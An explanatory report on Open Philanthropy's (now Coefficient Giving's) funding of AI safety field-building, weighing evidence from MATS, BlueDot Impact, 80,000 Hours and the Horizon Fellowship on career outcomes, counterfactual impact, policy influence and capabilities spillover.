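# Open Philanthropy's AI safety talent pipeline: track record and influence

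## What did Open Philanthropy fund, and what would show that it mattered?

Open Philanthropy is the former name of Coefficient Giving, an American organization that recommends grants in global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research and the prevention of global catastrophes. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The organization changed its name on 18 November 2025, saying it wanted to work with many more donors, and turned its program areas into funds that outsiders could pay into (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Alexander Berger (2026) wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that its giving totaled more than $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

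Open Philanthropy began making grants on AI risk in 2015, out of concern that advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe if people misuse them or lose control of them. Some of the grants pay for research or policy work. Others pay for field-building, which means increasing the number or skill of the people in a field. Most of the field-building money goes through one team, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Open Philanthropy said the team aimed to get more people working to prevent catastrophes, with a special focus on AI and biosecurity. The team was previously called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism is the view that the far future matters greatly in deciding how to do so.

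Asya Bergal, who joined Open Philanthropy in 2021 and works on the team, says that it has 11 staff, who make up a third of the funder's AI grantmaking capacity, and that it gave over $150 million in 2025. The funder's AI policy team directed over $140 million that year, according to Coefficient Giving's 2026 job advertisement *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*.

Newer spending figures are available only for field-building, technical safety research and security combined. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and a forecast of over $1 billion for 2026. This does not mean that spending on recruitment and training is rising sixfold. A single 2026 grant to Resolution, a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, was $160 million, about as much as the capacity-building team gave in total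 in 2025.

Cumulative totals also don't measure spending on the AI talent pipeline alone. By Open Philanthropy's count, the program had made more than 1,270 grants worth over $440 million by May 2025, but that includes biosecurity and general support for effective altruism. A successor fund, Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, totals over $400 million across some 250 grants. That fund covers work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, so the two totals are not comparable.

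The case for spending on people rests on what Bergal calls the multiplier effect. Someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI risk nearly doubles their own lifetime contribution. Bergal names two conditions: the persuader must not give up more valuable direct work, and people must be persuadable at a reasonable cost. She thinks the second condition clearly holds. In *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding*, her colleague Abbey credits field-building programs with much of the recent progress in AI safety and governance. Both work for the team whose grants are in question, which is a reason to ask what would count as independent evidence.

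### The stages of the pipeline

The talent pipeline runs from first hearing about AI risk, through courses, advice and fellowships, to a job. Open Philanthropy has funded work at every stage.

People usually first learn about AI safety through a book, a website or a student group. Marius Hobbhahn told Bergal that someone handed him Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. He later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. The team's larger grantees include university groups and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and student summits where newcomers meet people already working on AI safety.

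BlueDot Impact started in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge and now runs free introductory courses online, in which small cohorts work through a syllabus together. More than 10,000 people have taken them, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*. Good Ventures reports that Open Philanthropy recommended $25,649,888 for BlueDot over three years in June 2025.

80,000 Hours is a career advice organization that publishes research on careers, runs a job board and advises people individually. Open Philanthropy listed thirteen grants to it, the latest from 2025, totaling about $39.4 million. Roughly $10.6 million of that was for marketing, so Open Philanthropy was paying to enlarge the organization's audience as well as to serve the people it already reached.

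A smaller number go on to research fellowships. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs participants with experienced researchers for supervised research, and offers talks, workshops and contact with the AI safety community in Berkeley. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) lists two grants to MATS totaling $3,382,029. In spring 2025, Good Ventures also listed $1,686,290 for a summer fellowship at PIBBSS, which brings in researchers from other disciplines, and $350,000 for one at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative.

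Constellation, another large grantee, is a research center in Berkeley that gives AI safety organizations a shared workplace and runs its own fellowships. Between 2022 and 2025, the funder also paid $7,486,651 directly to individuals who needed money while changing careers, according to Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions*. The last step in the pipeline is a job, and the funder finances many of the employers too. In 2026 it recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. This makes it harder to judge the courses and fellowships by their graduates' jobs, because the same funder may have funded both the training and the job.

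Real careers follow the order loosely. Max, one of the people Bergal asked, met an engineer at a small retreat, got an offer to be a teaching assistant at Redwood's machine learning bootcamp, and had three weeks to learn the material. He expected to stay in the Bay Area for three days but stayed six weeks. He then did an internship and got a job offer from someone he had met during it, and the account includes no course or career adviser.

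### The size of the workforce

If the spending worked, the field should have grown, and it has. The usual figures come from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He counts full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one. He estimated about 400 in 2022 (300 in technical research and 100 in policy, governance and advocacy) and about 1,100 in 2025 (600 and 500, respectively).

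McAleese built the 2025 figure from a list of 70 technical and 49 non-technical organizations. He found them with web searches and Google's Gemini Deep Research tool, and Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, also shared data. For each organization, he looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then chose a number he calls "an intuitive guess".

McAleese's analysis misses some people who work on AI safety. Readers pointed to academics who don't use the label and to Chinese research institutes, and he agreed that he had counted the staff of AI safety organizations as a proxy for the field. The analysis also overcounts in places. He estimated 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of its staff replied that perhaps a quarter of the work there was relevant.

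The figures for the large AI companies are the least certain. McAleese counts 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Parmy Olson's rough count for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), was far higher, at about 373 people across those three companies and xAI, including around 200 at OpenAI, according to a summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. A year's hiring is unlikely to explain the gap between 15 and 200 at OpenAI, so the two were probably counting different kinds of work. McAleese looked for teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and he says he may have undercounted.

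Treating 400 and 1,100 as points on the same trend line has another problem. One reader noticed that McAleese's new data put more than 100 technical researchers in the field in 2016, while his old data had fewer than 50. Based on past revisions of that kind, the reader thought the current figure might be too low by 50 to 100 percent. McAleese explained that he had found more organizations and that he now counts each organization at its present headcount for every year since its founding. His growth rate for technical staff, 21 percent a year, therefore reflects only organizations opening and closing, not hiring within existing ones.

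The latest estimate, which is looser still, comes from an October 2026 interview with Dewi Erwan, the chief executive of BlueDot Impact. Erwan said "something like two to three thousand" people have full-time work that is meant to help AI turn out well. That definition covers more kinds of work than McAleese's list, so the higher number does not mean the field doubled in a year.

All these counts show that the field is small and has grown, but they show little about why it grew. McAleese's 2025 total includes 135 full-time equivalents at the UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, three government bodies that did not exist in 2022. Governments created those posts after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject. Open Philanthropy's grants may have helped to supply people who could fill them, but a headcount cannot separate the effect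 of the grants from the effect of governments' decisions to create the posts.

### What a graduate's job does and does not prove

Evidence about individuals looks more promising, since a program can at least report where its graduates went, but much is still missing. Suppose Lena, a software engineer, takes an online course in January, has a career advice call in March, spends the summer on a research fellowship, and in November starts work at a government safety institute, a state body that tests and studies advanced AI. All three programs would report her as a success.

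The people running each program want to know its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose Lena had been reading about AI risk for two years, was already saving to change careers, and would have found a similar job a year later without the programs. Then the programs gained the field one year of her work, and counting her whole career would greatly overstate their effect. One of Bergal's colleagues at Coefficient Giving describes a similar history. Early on, the colleague received a career grant from the funder and a fellowship at GovAI, a research center on AI governance, but writes: "I probably would've eventually found my way into AI governance work regardless". The programs made it happen much faster. For a funder that thinks transformative AI could arrive within a few years, a year gained may be worth a good deal.

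Lena may also have displaced another candidate. The institute had one vacancy, and its second choice was Tom. If Tom goes back to his job at a bank, AI safety has no more workers than it would have had without Lena, and the field gains only to the extent that she does the job better than he would have. If Tom finds another safety job, or if the institute would have left the post empty rather than hire him, the field gains a whole extra worker. The size of the gain therefore depends on whether employers are short of good candidates or short of money. Coefficient Giving maintains that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and if that is right, displacement should be modest.

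When several programs help the same person, their counterfactual effects do not have to add up to one. Suppose Lena needed all three programs and would have given up without any one of them. Each program then has an effect of one worker, so adding the effects counts her three times. Now suppose that either the course or the advice call would have been enough. Removing just one changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero even though the pair mattered. Actual careers also involve several overlapping influences. Catherine, another of the people in Bergal's essay, found 80,000 Hours before university, joined the effective altruism group at Oxford, did two fellowships, and then applied to Open Philanthropy itself. A funder that had paid for every step could measure their combined effect without dividing the credit, but other funders usually paid for some of the steps. Hobbhahn, for example,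 began his safety research on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund before he went to MATS.

Selection bias distorts results when the people who enter a program or answer a survey differ from those who don't. A fellowship that picks the one applicant in twenty with the best publications will have impressive graduates even if it teaches them nothing. A survey of former participants is also biased if those with good jobs are more likely to reply. Bergal's career stories are openly selective, since she asked people she thought were already doing high-impact work, which excluded anyone who took the same courses and went back to an ordinary job.

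A program could deal with much of this by choosing at random among applicants it rates as equally good, then following both those it accepted and those it rejected for several years. If that isn't possible, it could compare the people it barely admitted with those it barely rejected. Either design would correct for ambition and talent, but not for displacement. If Lena, a fellow, gets a job instead of Tom, a rejected applicant, the result would count as a success whether or not the field gained anybody.

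Even a good trial of one fellowship would not show how much it matters to have such fellowships at all. Rejected applicants can join another program that Open Philanthropy supports, in which case the trial would show only how much better one fellowship is than another, which might be very little. Measuring the overall value of the fellowships would require a comparison group of similar people whom none of the grants had reached, and such people are hard to find after a decade of books, courses and student groups. Open Philanthropy has instead relied mostly on surveys in 2020 and 2023 that asked people in or near the field what had shaped their careers.

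## What career outcomes do MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours report?

Several programs that Open Philanthropy funded publish their own career figures, and the most impressive comes from MATS. In a 2026 recruitment email, MATS wrote that 80 percent of the alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10 percent have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active. MATS had given both percentages in its autumn 2025 call for applications, where it added that more than 200 alumni were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research and similar organizations.

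MATS does not explain in these announcements how it arrived at 80 percent, including whether it counted doctoral students or people doing research alone on savings, and what it did about alumni it could not find. In its call for summer 2026, MATS applied the figure to "about 80% of alumni", without the limit to people who finished before 2025. Ryan Kidd, now MATS's chief executive, has described the 10 percent as people who founded AI safety "orgs or teams", which might include someone who started a new team inside an existing company, though few people would call that a startup.

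The 80 percent figure could still be sound. In 2024 MATS told a reader that it was tracing where each alumnus ended up, mostly from public information, because its survey data were incomplete. If the figure comes from that work, it would include people who never answer surveys. But MATS doesn't mention the tracing in any of the announcements.

### What MATS alumni told the surveys

MATS published its older 2024 survey in much more detail. It asked alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, what they were doing, and 72 people (46 percent) replied. Of those, 78 percent were in alignment work, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some 49 percent of respondents had alignment jobs or internships, and the other 29 percent were doing independent alignment research.

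If the 72 respondents were 46 percent of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and 85 did not reply. About 56 respondents (78 percent) were in the field, so the true share was between 36 percent, if no nonrespondents were in the field, and 90 percent, if all of them were. If independent researchers are not counted as in the field, the range is 22 to 76 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but the true share was more likely below 78 percent than above it, because alumni in the field were probably more likely to reply. For the share to reach 80 percent across these four programs, 70 of the 85 nonrespondents would have had to be in the field, a slightly higher share than among respondents. This doesn't refute the newer claim, which covers later programs, a later date and a broader category of work ("safety/security").

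Whether to count independent researchers matters because some people do independent research while looking for a job. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful. MATS gave a fuller breakdown for fellows who stayed on for its spring 2024 extension. Within five months of finishing, 61 percent were working full time on AI safety. But only 6 percent were at technical safety organizations, while 33 percent were doing independent research, 22 percent were pursuing a PhD and 17 percent had not found a job by December 2024.

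The 2024 survey also has some evidence on MATS's counterfactual effect, all based on alumni's own judgment. Asked about their publications, 78 percent said the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, which reported these two quite different answers as one number. Ten percent said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk.

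Another result has attracted more criticism. 30 percent of respondents said they would have come without any stipend, at a time when MATS was paying $4,800 a month. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be reporting how well it selects people as its effect on them. Selection bias is a fair concern, but the stipend answer is weak evidence for it. People also work unpaid when they expect to learn a lot, and 72 percent of respondents called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value. The stipend answer does suggest that MATS could have paid some fellows less without losing them.

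MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. The results appear in *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 analyses generated on 10 May 2026 from MATS's internal data to help design the next admissions round. It names no author, but its purpose and data suggest that it was written by someone working at or for MATS, not an outside evaluator. *MATS fellow selection* acknowledges that alumni chose whether to take part, that engaged and successful ones were more likely to do so, and that the results are best read as an upper bound.

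The figures are hard to use even as an upper bound. According to the text of the MATS survey analysis, between 50 and "80%+" of respondents worked at AI safety organizations, depending on the cohort. The accompanying table covers 106 of the respondents, and its rows add up to 95 percent at AI safety organizations and 81 percent at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Both can be true only if the two categories overlap heavily, as they would if safety staff at Anthropic counted in each. The code may also have misclassified the answers. Of the 106, 33 came from the eighth program, which ran that same summer, and 18 of those had gone on to its extension, so their "current work" may have been MATS itself.

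The text also doesn't match the table on what alumni gained. According to the text, professional connections and a stronger résumé "dominate the list", and people named skills less often. In the table, research or technical skill comes first, as it did in 2024, with 32 respondents, followed by a stronger résumé (30), connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). The writer may have meant that connections, résumés and references together were named more often than skills, which is true. The difference matters because a good reference may only help a fellow get a job that another candidate would have got, while research skill is useful wherever a fellow ends up.

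In a September 2026 job advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), MATS wrote that its understanding of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be". It wants the new analyst to work to a standard of "counterfactual, marginal impact — not raw outcome counts", and the 80 percent figure is a raw outcome count.

Kidd argues that people are judging MATS by the wrong measure. In a comment on Thomas-Walters's article, he wrote that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it deliberately picks the strongest applicants, many of whom would have entered the field eventually. Success would then be measured in months saved per fellow, but MATS has published only the answers about publication dates. Kidd also says that Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact and never released them, so the funder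 may know much more than outsiders can check.

### BlueDot's 2022 course and its current claim

BlueDot's most informative figures come from one course on AI alignment, which its founders ran in 2022 while they worked at EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group. They received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people. They judged from the application forms and CVs that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 they searched for all the participants' LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts, and also sent a survey. They concluded that 123 were by then working on AI safety more or less full time, an increase of 105.

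Looking everyone up avoids much of the nonresponse problem in the MATS surveys, since participants who ignore a questionnaire can still be found on LinkedIn. However, the organizers were evaluating their own course, and they used different evidence at the two dates. Someone who left a side project off the application form in 2022 but blogged about AI safety in 2024 could appear to have changed careers.

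Of the 105 people, 85 had already written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety, and the organizers claim only that the course sped up their entry into the field. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and the organizers believe most of them would not be in the field without the course.

The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. That comes to roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 extra workers and £7,500 for each of the 20. Even £7,500 is very little to spend on a career change, about what MATS paid one fellow in stipends over two months in 2023.

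The £7,500 figure is probably too low. The £440 paid only for the course, and some of the 20 may have gone on to fellowships or grants that cost far more. ChatGPT also came out between the two counts, and a person with no interest in AI safety in January 2022 might well have developed one by 2024 without any course. But the figure would be lower if it counted the 85 people the course may have sped up. If it brought each of them into the field three months early, that would add about 21 years of work. The organizers reported no outcomes for the 108 applicants they turned away, which would have given some idea of how many people entered the field in those two years anyway.

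BlueDot Impact now makes a broader claim with less evidence, stating on its website that 25 percent of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. It does not define "impactful" and, as Thomas-Walters points out, does not give the number of people counted or the method. BlueDot also teaches biosecurity, so some of the roles may be unrelated to AI.

A rough check suggests that BlueDot's 25 percent figure either uses a broad definition or covers only some of its alumni. A quarter of all alumni would be more than 2,500 people, about as many as BlueDot's chief executive estimates work in the whole field, and BlueDot's graduates cannot hold almost all of the field's jobs. The figure may cover only recent courses, or it may count part-time and volunteer roles, or people who were already in the field and changed jobs. The 2022 figure of 36 percent doesn't show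 which explanation is right, because it describes where people were after two years and includes the 18 who started out in AI safety.

### Placements by 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours works closer to the hiring decision, so it can survey employers as well as job seekers. For its latest job board survey, described in its *Half-year update* for late 2025, it contacted 91 organizations and learned of about 181 new placements. At the 45 organizations that gave usable answers about applicant quality, people from the job board made up 20.8 percent of the top candidates. Employers reported more weak applicants from the board than in 2024, although their median satisfaction stayed at 8 out of 10.

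The 181 placements cover more than AI safety jobs. The board also lists work in global health, climate change and animal welfare, and 80,000 Hours' placement totals include volunteer positions, scholarships and fellowships. MATS is one of those fellowships, so both programs can count the same person. The total also leaves out some placements. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) estimated that the true number could be up to three times what it had recorded. Correcting for both problems would still not show how many people found their positions because of the board, since someone who clicked on a vacancy there might have seen it advertised elsewhere a day later.

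The figures for 80,000 Hours' candidate searches are more informative. In these searches, a hiring manager describes a role and 80,000 Hours sends back a list of suitable people. The roles are in AI safety and governance, including some relevant biosecurity roles. Between 2023 and its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements on which the search had some counterfactual effect, or about one for every 20 searches. Each search took two to five hours before 80,000 Hours automated most of the work, which would mean 40 to 100 hours of staff time per placement. The number of placements may rise, since many of the searches were recent when it published the review.

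80,000 Hours makes a stronger claim about 15 placements from 2025. It thinks these roles probably would not have been filled without its search. Its evidence is that, in each case, the employer was not already considering the person, who had not applied by any other route. This is good evidence that the employer would not otherwise have hired that person, but it doesn't show that the role would have stayed empty, because the employer might have hired the next candidate on its own list. 80,000 Hours could find out by asking hiring managers who their second choice was. Employers do have other ways to find people. In an August 2026 job advertisement, 80,000 Hours wrote that roughly half of the people eventually hired for roles it had searched for were never in its database.

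80,000 Hours gives around 1,400 one-to-one advice calls a year, but there are no comparable figures for their results. Its 2025 review reported an average usefulness rating of 6.03 out of 7 for the 2024 calls. 80,000 Hours warned that the review was "more positively framed than it otherwise would be" because it was short, but the review did include one disappointing result. After spending $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertising and YouTube sponsorships, 80,000 Hours found that the advertisements were not attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it had hoped, and decided to cut the spending.

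### Following the people who just missed out

Thomas-Walters reviewed 17 talent programs, including MATS and BlueDot, and found that none had published results for a comparison group. She proposes comparing narrowly accepted applicants with narrowly rejected ones. She suggests that the main outcome be whether they work full time on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision. Anyone can usually check this on LinkedIn, so the result would not depend on who answers a survey.

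MATS had about 120 places in summer 2026, and 2,203 people applied. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage* reports that screening and a scored review left 804 people, who applied to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them as people they would take. MATS offered places to 126 of those and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

The 63 people on the waiting list are the best comparison group, because each had a mentor who wanted them. Thomas-Walters would compare applicants just above and just below a cutoff in application score. That wouldn't work well at MATS, because the score only decides which applicants the mentors consider. Applicants who barely passed the cutoff almost never got a place, so nearly everyone on either side of it missed the program.

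The waitlisted applicants are probably close in ability to the fellows who got in. *MATS fellow selection* reports that in three earlier cohorts, the information in the applications explained only 8 to 34 percent of the variation in how mentors later rated their fellows. Mentors also see interviews and work tests, so the waitlisted applicants may be slightly weaker on average, which would make MATS look a little better than it is. Waitlisted applicants who reapply and get into a later cohort would make it look worse than it is.

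Small sample size is the bigger problem. If around 60 percent of these people end up in AI safety, comparing 126 people with 63 would reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. Pooling four cohorts of that size would lower this threshold to about 10 points, and smaller programs would have to combine their data.

Kidd has objected to a more demanding design, in which MATS would pick at random among its best applicants. He argues that mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing whom they work with, and that with only a few years left before AI matches human abilities, MATS can't spare a cohort for an experiment. Thomas-Walters replied that her version needs no lottery and doesn't change who gets a place. She seems to be right, since MATS holds application data going back to its sixth program, in summer 2024, and those applicants passed the eighteen-month mark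 long ago.

A more serious difficulty is that much of a fellowship's value may come from a few exceptional people who were never near the admissions cutoff. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", and one organization like that could be worth more than a whole cohort of ordinary placements. Thomas-Walters answers that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That may hold for getting a job, but it is less clear for founding an organization, which can depend on meeting the right co-founder. The comparison would be much more useful for deciding whether to fund 150 places instead of 120 than for deciding whether MATS should exist.

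## How many went to AI companies and government, and was that a gain?

The broadest study of where fellows go next is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, for which he read LinkedIn profiles by hand as part of a summer project. He found 647 participants and alumni of nine "late-stage" fellowships, meaning ones he thought could lead straight to a job. Of these, 218 came from MATS and 118 from GovAI. The rest came from ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Apart Labs, PIBBSS, Tarbell and IAPS.

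Clay counted 139 people (21.5 percent) who had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 did one afterwards, so about 13 must have done both. He thought the onward moves looked inefficient, but one reader compared them to a student's several internships, and another pointed out that some people need six months of funding and mentorship to change careers while others need three. The overlap also gives a rough idea of how much double counting there is between programs. Clay found 13 direct moves between GovAI and ERA, a Cambridge fellowship. The true overlap is probably above 21.5 percent, because people tend to leave less competitive fellowships off their profiles.

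Clay's preliminary finding is that about 80 percent of alumni work in AI safety. He could only find people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he guesses that they make up a third to a half of all alumni. For MATS, which reports 446 alumni, the share is about half. One reader suspected that many of the missing people had left the field and no longer saw a reason to list MATS. If so, the 80 percent figure is too high. Clay also had no formal definition of AI safety work, and he reached the figure quickly with AI tools and his own judgment.

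### Jobs at AI companies

A reader asked Clay how many alumni worked at frontier labs, and how many of those did capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. Clay roughly estimated 4.5 percent, or around 30 people, excluding anyone explicitly on a safety team. If the alumni he missed are like the ones he found, the nine fellowships together have sent about 60 to 90 such people to the labs.

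Not all of them do capabilities work. Some may work in policy or security, and a safety researcher could easily be counted in the 4.5 percent if their profile says only "member of technical staff", a title that Anthropic and OpenAI both use. The estimate also doesn't show how many alumni joined AI companies in total, because it leaves out the safety teams.

MATS's 2025 alumni survey appears to give a far higher figure, 81 percent. The "frontier lab" column behind it ranges from 50 to 100 percent by cohort, and some cohorts are tiny. Two are at 100 percent. One has only four people, and the other consists of the 18 respondents on the summer 2025 extension, who are unlikely to have all had jobs at frontier labs while they were still MATS fellows. MATS treated missing answers as a "no", so blanks shouldn't have inflated the column. Perhaps "frontier lab" included a mentor's employer or a past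 internship. Unless MATS's definition rules out such things, the column isn't a reliable placement rate.

Individual histories show more clearly what the jobs are. In Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Neel Nanda recalls expecting to go into finance. After a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships, he took a job at Anthropic, and he is now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. Gabriel Wu took part in Harvard's student AI safety group and an interpretability bootcamp, and works on alignment at OpenAI.

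Geoffrey Irving has changed his mind about how much safety research belongs inside companies. He left DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute, became its chief scientist, and then left to start Resolution. At DeepMind he thought most of the safety work he wanted to see fitted better inside a company, which has the most capable models and the computing power. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls this "a bad take". He writes that some experiments need full access to a frontier model, but that company safety teams pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly out of groupthink, and independent groups could try others. Irving was about to found an independent group, so he had an interest in this conclusion. Still, he has worked both inside and outside companies, and his account is a reason not to assume that a safety job at a frontier lab is the best result a fellowship can produce.

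### Jobs in government

There are fewer figures for government safety institutes. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 135 full-time equivalents at the UK, European and US bodies, which sets a rough upper limit on how many graduates could have been working there in 2025. MATS lists the UK institute among its alumni's employers but doesn't say how many work there. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* groups the sectors together, referring to alumni "across industry, academia & governments".

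The remaining evidence is a few individual cases. One respondent in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) was working on AI policy in the US government and planned to stay, mainly to build experience. Irving went to the UK institute straight from a company, which shows that the institutes can also recruit senior people without a fellowship.

Irving does give an example of what a technical person can add in government. Within days of arriving, he was helping to get the technical details right in the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. He says much of the institute's other influence happens behind the scenes, where outsiders cannot check it. His essay is also a recruitment pitch for the institute.

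In Washington, the main program is the Horizon Fellowship, which places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. Horizon has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and another 35 in 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*. The number who have worked on AI inside government must be lower, because the total includes biotechnology specialists and people at think tanks.

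Horizon also advertises a "100% placement rate", but the fellowship is itself a placement, so this figure doesn't measure what fellows do afterwards. More usefully, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a notice for students that carries Horizon's own text, reports that over 90 percent of alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles. But people who apply for a policy fellowship in Washington usually want a policy career already, and some would have found one without the fellowship.

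Open Philanthropy funded Horizon, but it is unclear which of its teams made the grants. Horizon is not among the biggest grantees that Bergal lists for the capacity-building team, and the AI policy team is the other obvious candidate. If the policy team funded Horizon, its placements count toward Open Philanthropy's record but not the capacity-building program's.

### The charge of undue influence

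In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the report for Fortune, described an organization with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The forum post *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA* highlighted two worries in the report, that fellows might be sympathetic to the big AI companies because of their funder's connections and that they might draw attention to long-term risks that don't matter yet.

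Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies in which their funder has an interest. This complaint applies whatever the fellows believe. He also describes them as the AI industry's staffers, which goes further than the facts in Politico's report, where the money came from a philanthropic funder with ties to AI companies.

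Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organization. He said its founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. According to The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, he also denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in screening, training or placing fellows. Horizon said the program does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideological alignment.

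If these replies are accurate, Open Philanthropy was not directing individual fellows. But the replies don't answer Stretton's objection, which is about who pays. A funder can also influence policy by deciding which fellowships exist, even if it doesn't choose the fellows. And a program that grew out of one network will tend to attract people who already share its concerns, whether or not it screens applicants for them.

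Showing that the influence changed any law would take evidence that offices with fellows acted differently from similar offices without them. Later events suggest the network was far from dominant. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes a 2024 Politico report on a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, with Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch also involved. Representative Ted Lieu, who had declared himself "freaked out" by frontier models a year earlier, was by then co-chairing the House task force on AI and said he would need to know the specific threat before legislating.

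Donor influence can also show up in what goes unfunded. A commenter on the 2023 Politico report thought the funders' strategy of working inside AI companies deserved discussion, and cited the campaigner Holly Elmore. Elmore had written that many effective altruist institutions were unwilling to fund public advocacy for a pause in AI development because doing so could jeopardize their influence.

### Does the pipeline feed capabilities work?

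A more basic objection is that programs meant to make AI safer also train people who make it more powerful. In MATS's 2024 survey, one of 72 respondents (1.4 percent) said they worked on capabilities. MATS added two more who had answered too late for the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, though one also worked on alignment. The third described working on "AI safety-boosting startups", so respondents evidently understood the category differently.

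A newer figure is less favorable. In March 2026, a commenter writing for MATS in a discussion of Bergal's essay said that 8 of its alumni work in safety for every 1 in capabilities. The commenter was probably Ryan Kidd, since the comment updated an estimate he had published in 2023. If the ratio comes from the same data as MATS's claim that 80 percent of alumni work in safety or security, about 10 percent work in capabilities, or around 45 people. Clay's figures imply a ratio closer to 18 to 1, but his sample includes policy and journalism fellows, who have less opportunity to build models. The rise from 1.4 percent could mean that alumni move into capabilities work over time, or that those who had done so did not answer the earlier survey.

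The same commenter guessed that one extra safety researcher would make up for even 100 extra capabilities researchers, but added that 10 wouldn't be a crazy answer either. The reasoning is that one more person adds more to a small field than to a large one. Another participant illustrated this with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1.

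That example omits the effect of the 500 extra capabilities researchers on the time available for safety work, which they shorten. To include both effects, suppose that a field's progress grows with the logarithm of its size, so that every doubling adds the same amount. One more person then adds about 1/*N* to a field of *N* people. With 1,000 people in safety and 10,000 in capabilities, an extra safety researcher adds 0.1 percent and an extra capabilities researcher adds 0.01 percent. If equal percentage gains in the two fields cancel out, the neutral ratio is 1 to 10. For the ratio to reach 1 to 100 with the roughly 1,100 people in AI safety in 2025, there would have to be 110,000 people in capabilities, or a percentage gain in safety would have to matter more than the same gain in capabilities.

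Nobody has measured these effects, but the conclusion doesn't need a precise number. If eight alumni work on safety for every one who works on capabilities, the eight add 0.8 percent to safety while the one adds 0.01 percent to capabilities. The program then does net harm only if a 1 percent gain in capabilities does more than 80 times as much harm as a 1 percent gain in safety does good.

The calculation is more sensitive to who the capabilities researchers are. In *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023), Kidd valued one additional typical MATS fellow in safety at 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers, partly because most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation". Someone on Anthropic's pretraining team is not typical in that sense. At Kidd's 2023 rate, eight safety researchers offset 40 to 80 typical capabilities researchers, and one exceptional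 engineer at a frontier lab might conceivably matter that much. At the 2026 rate, the engineer would have to matter as much as 800, which is hard to believe, so the result depends heavily on which guess is closer.

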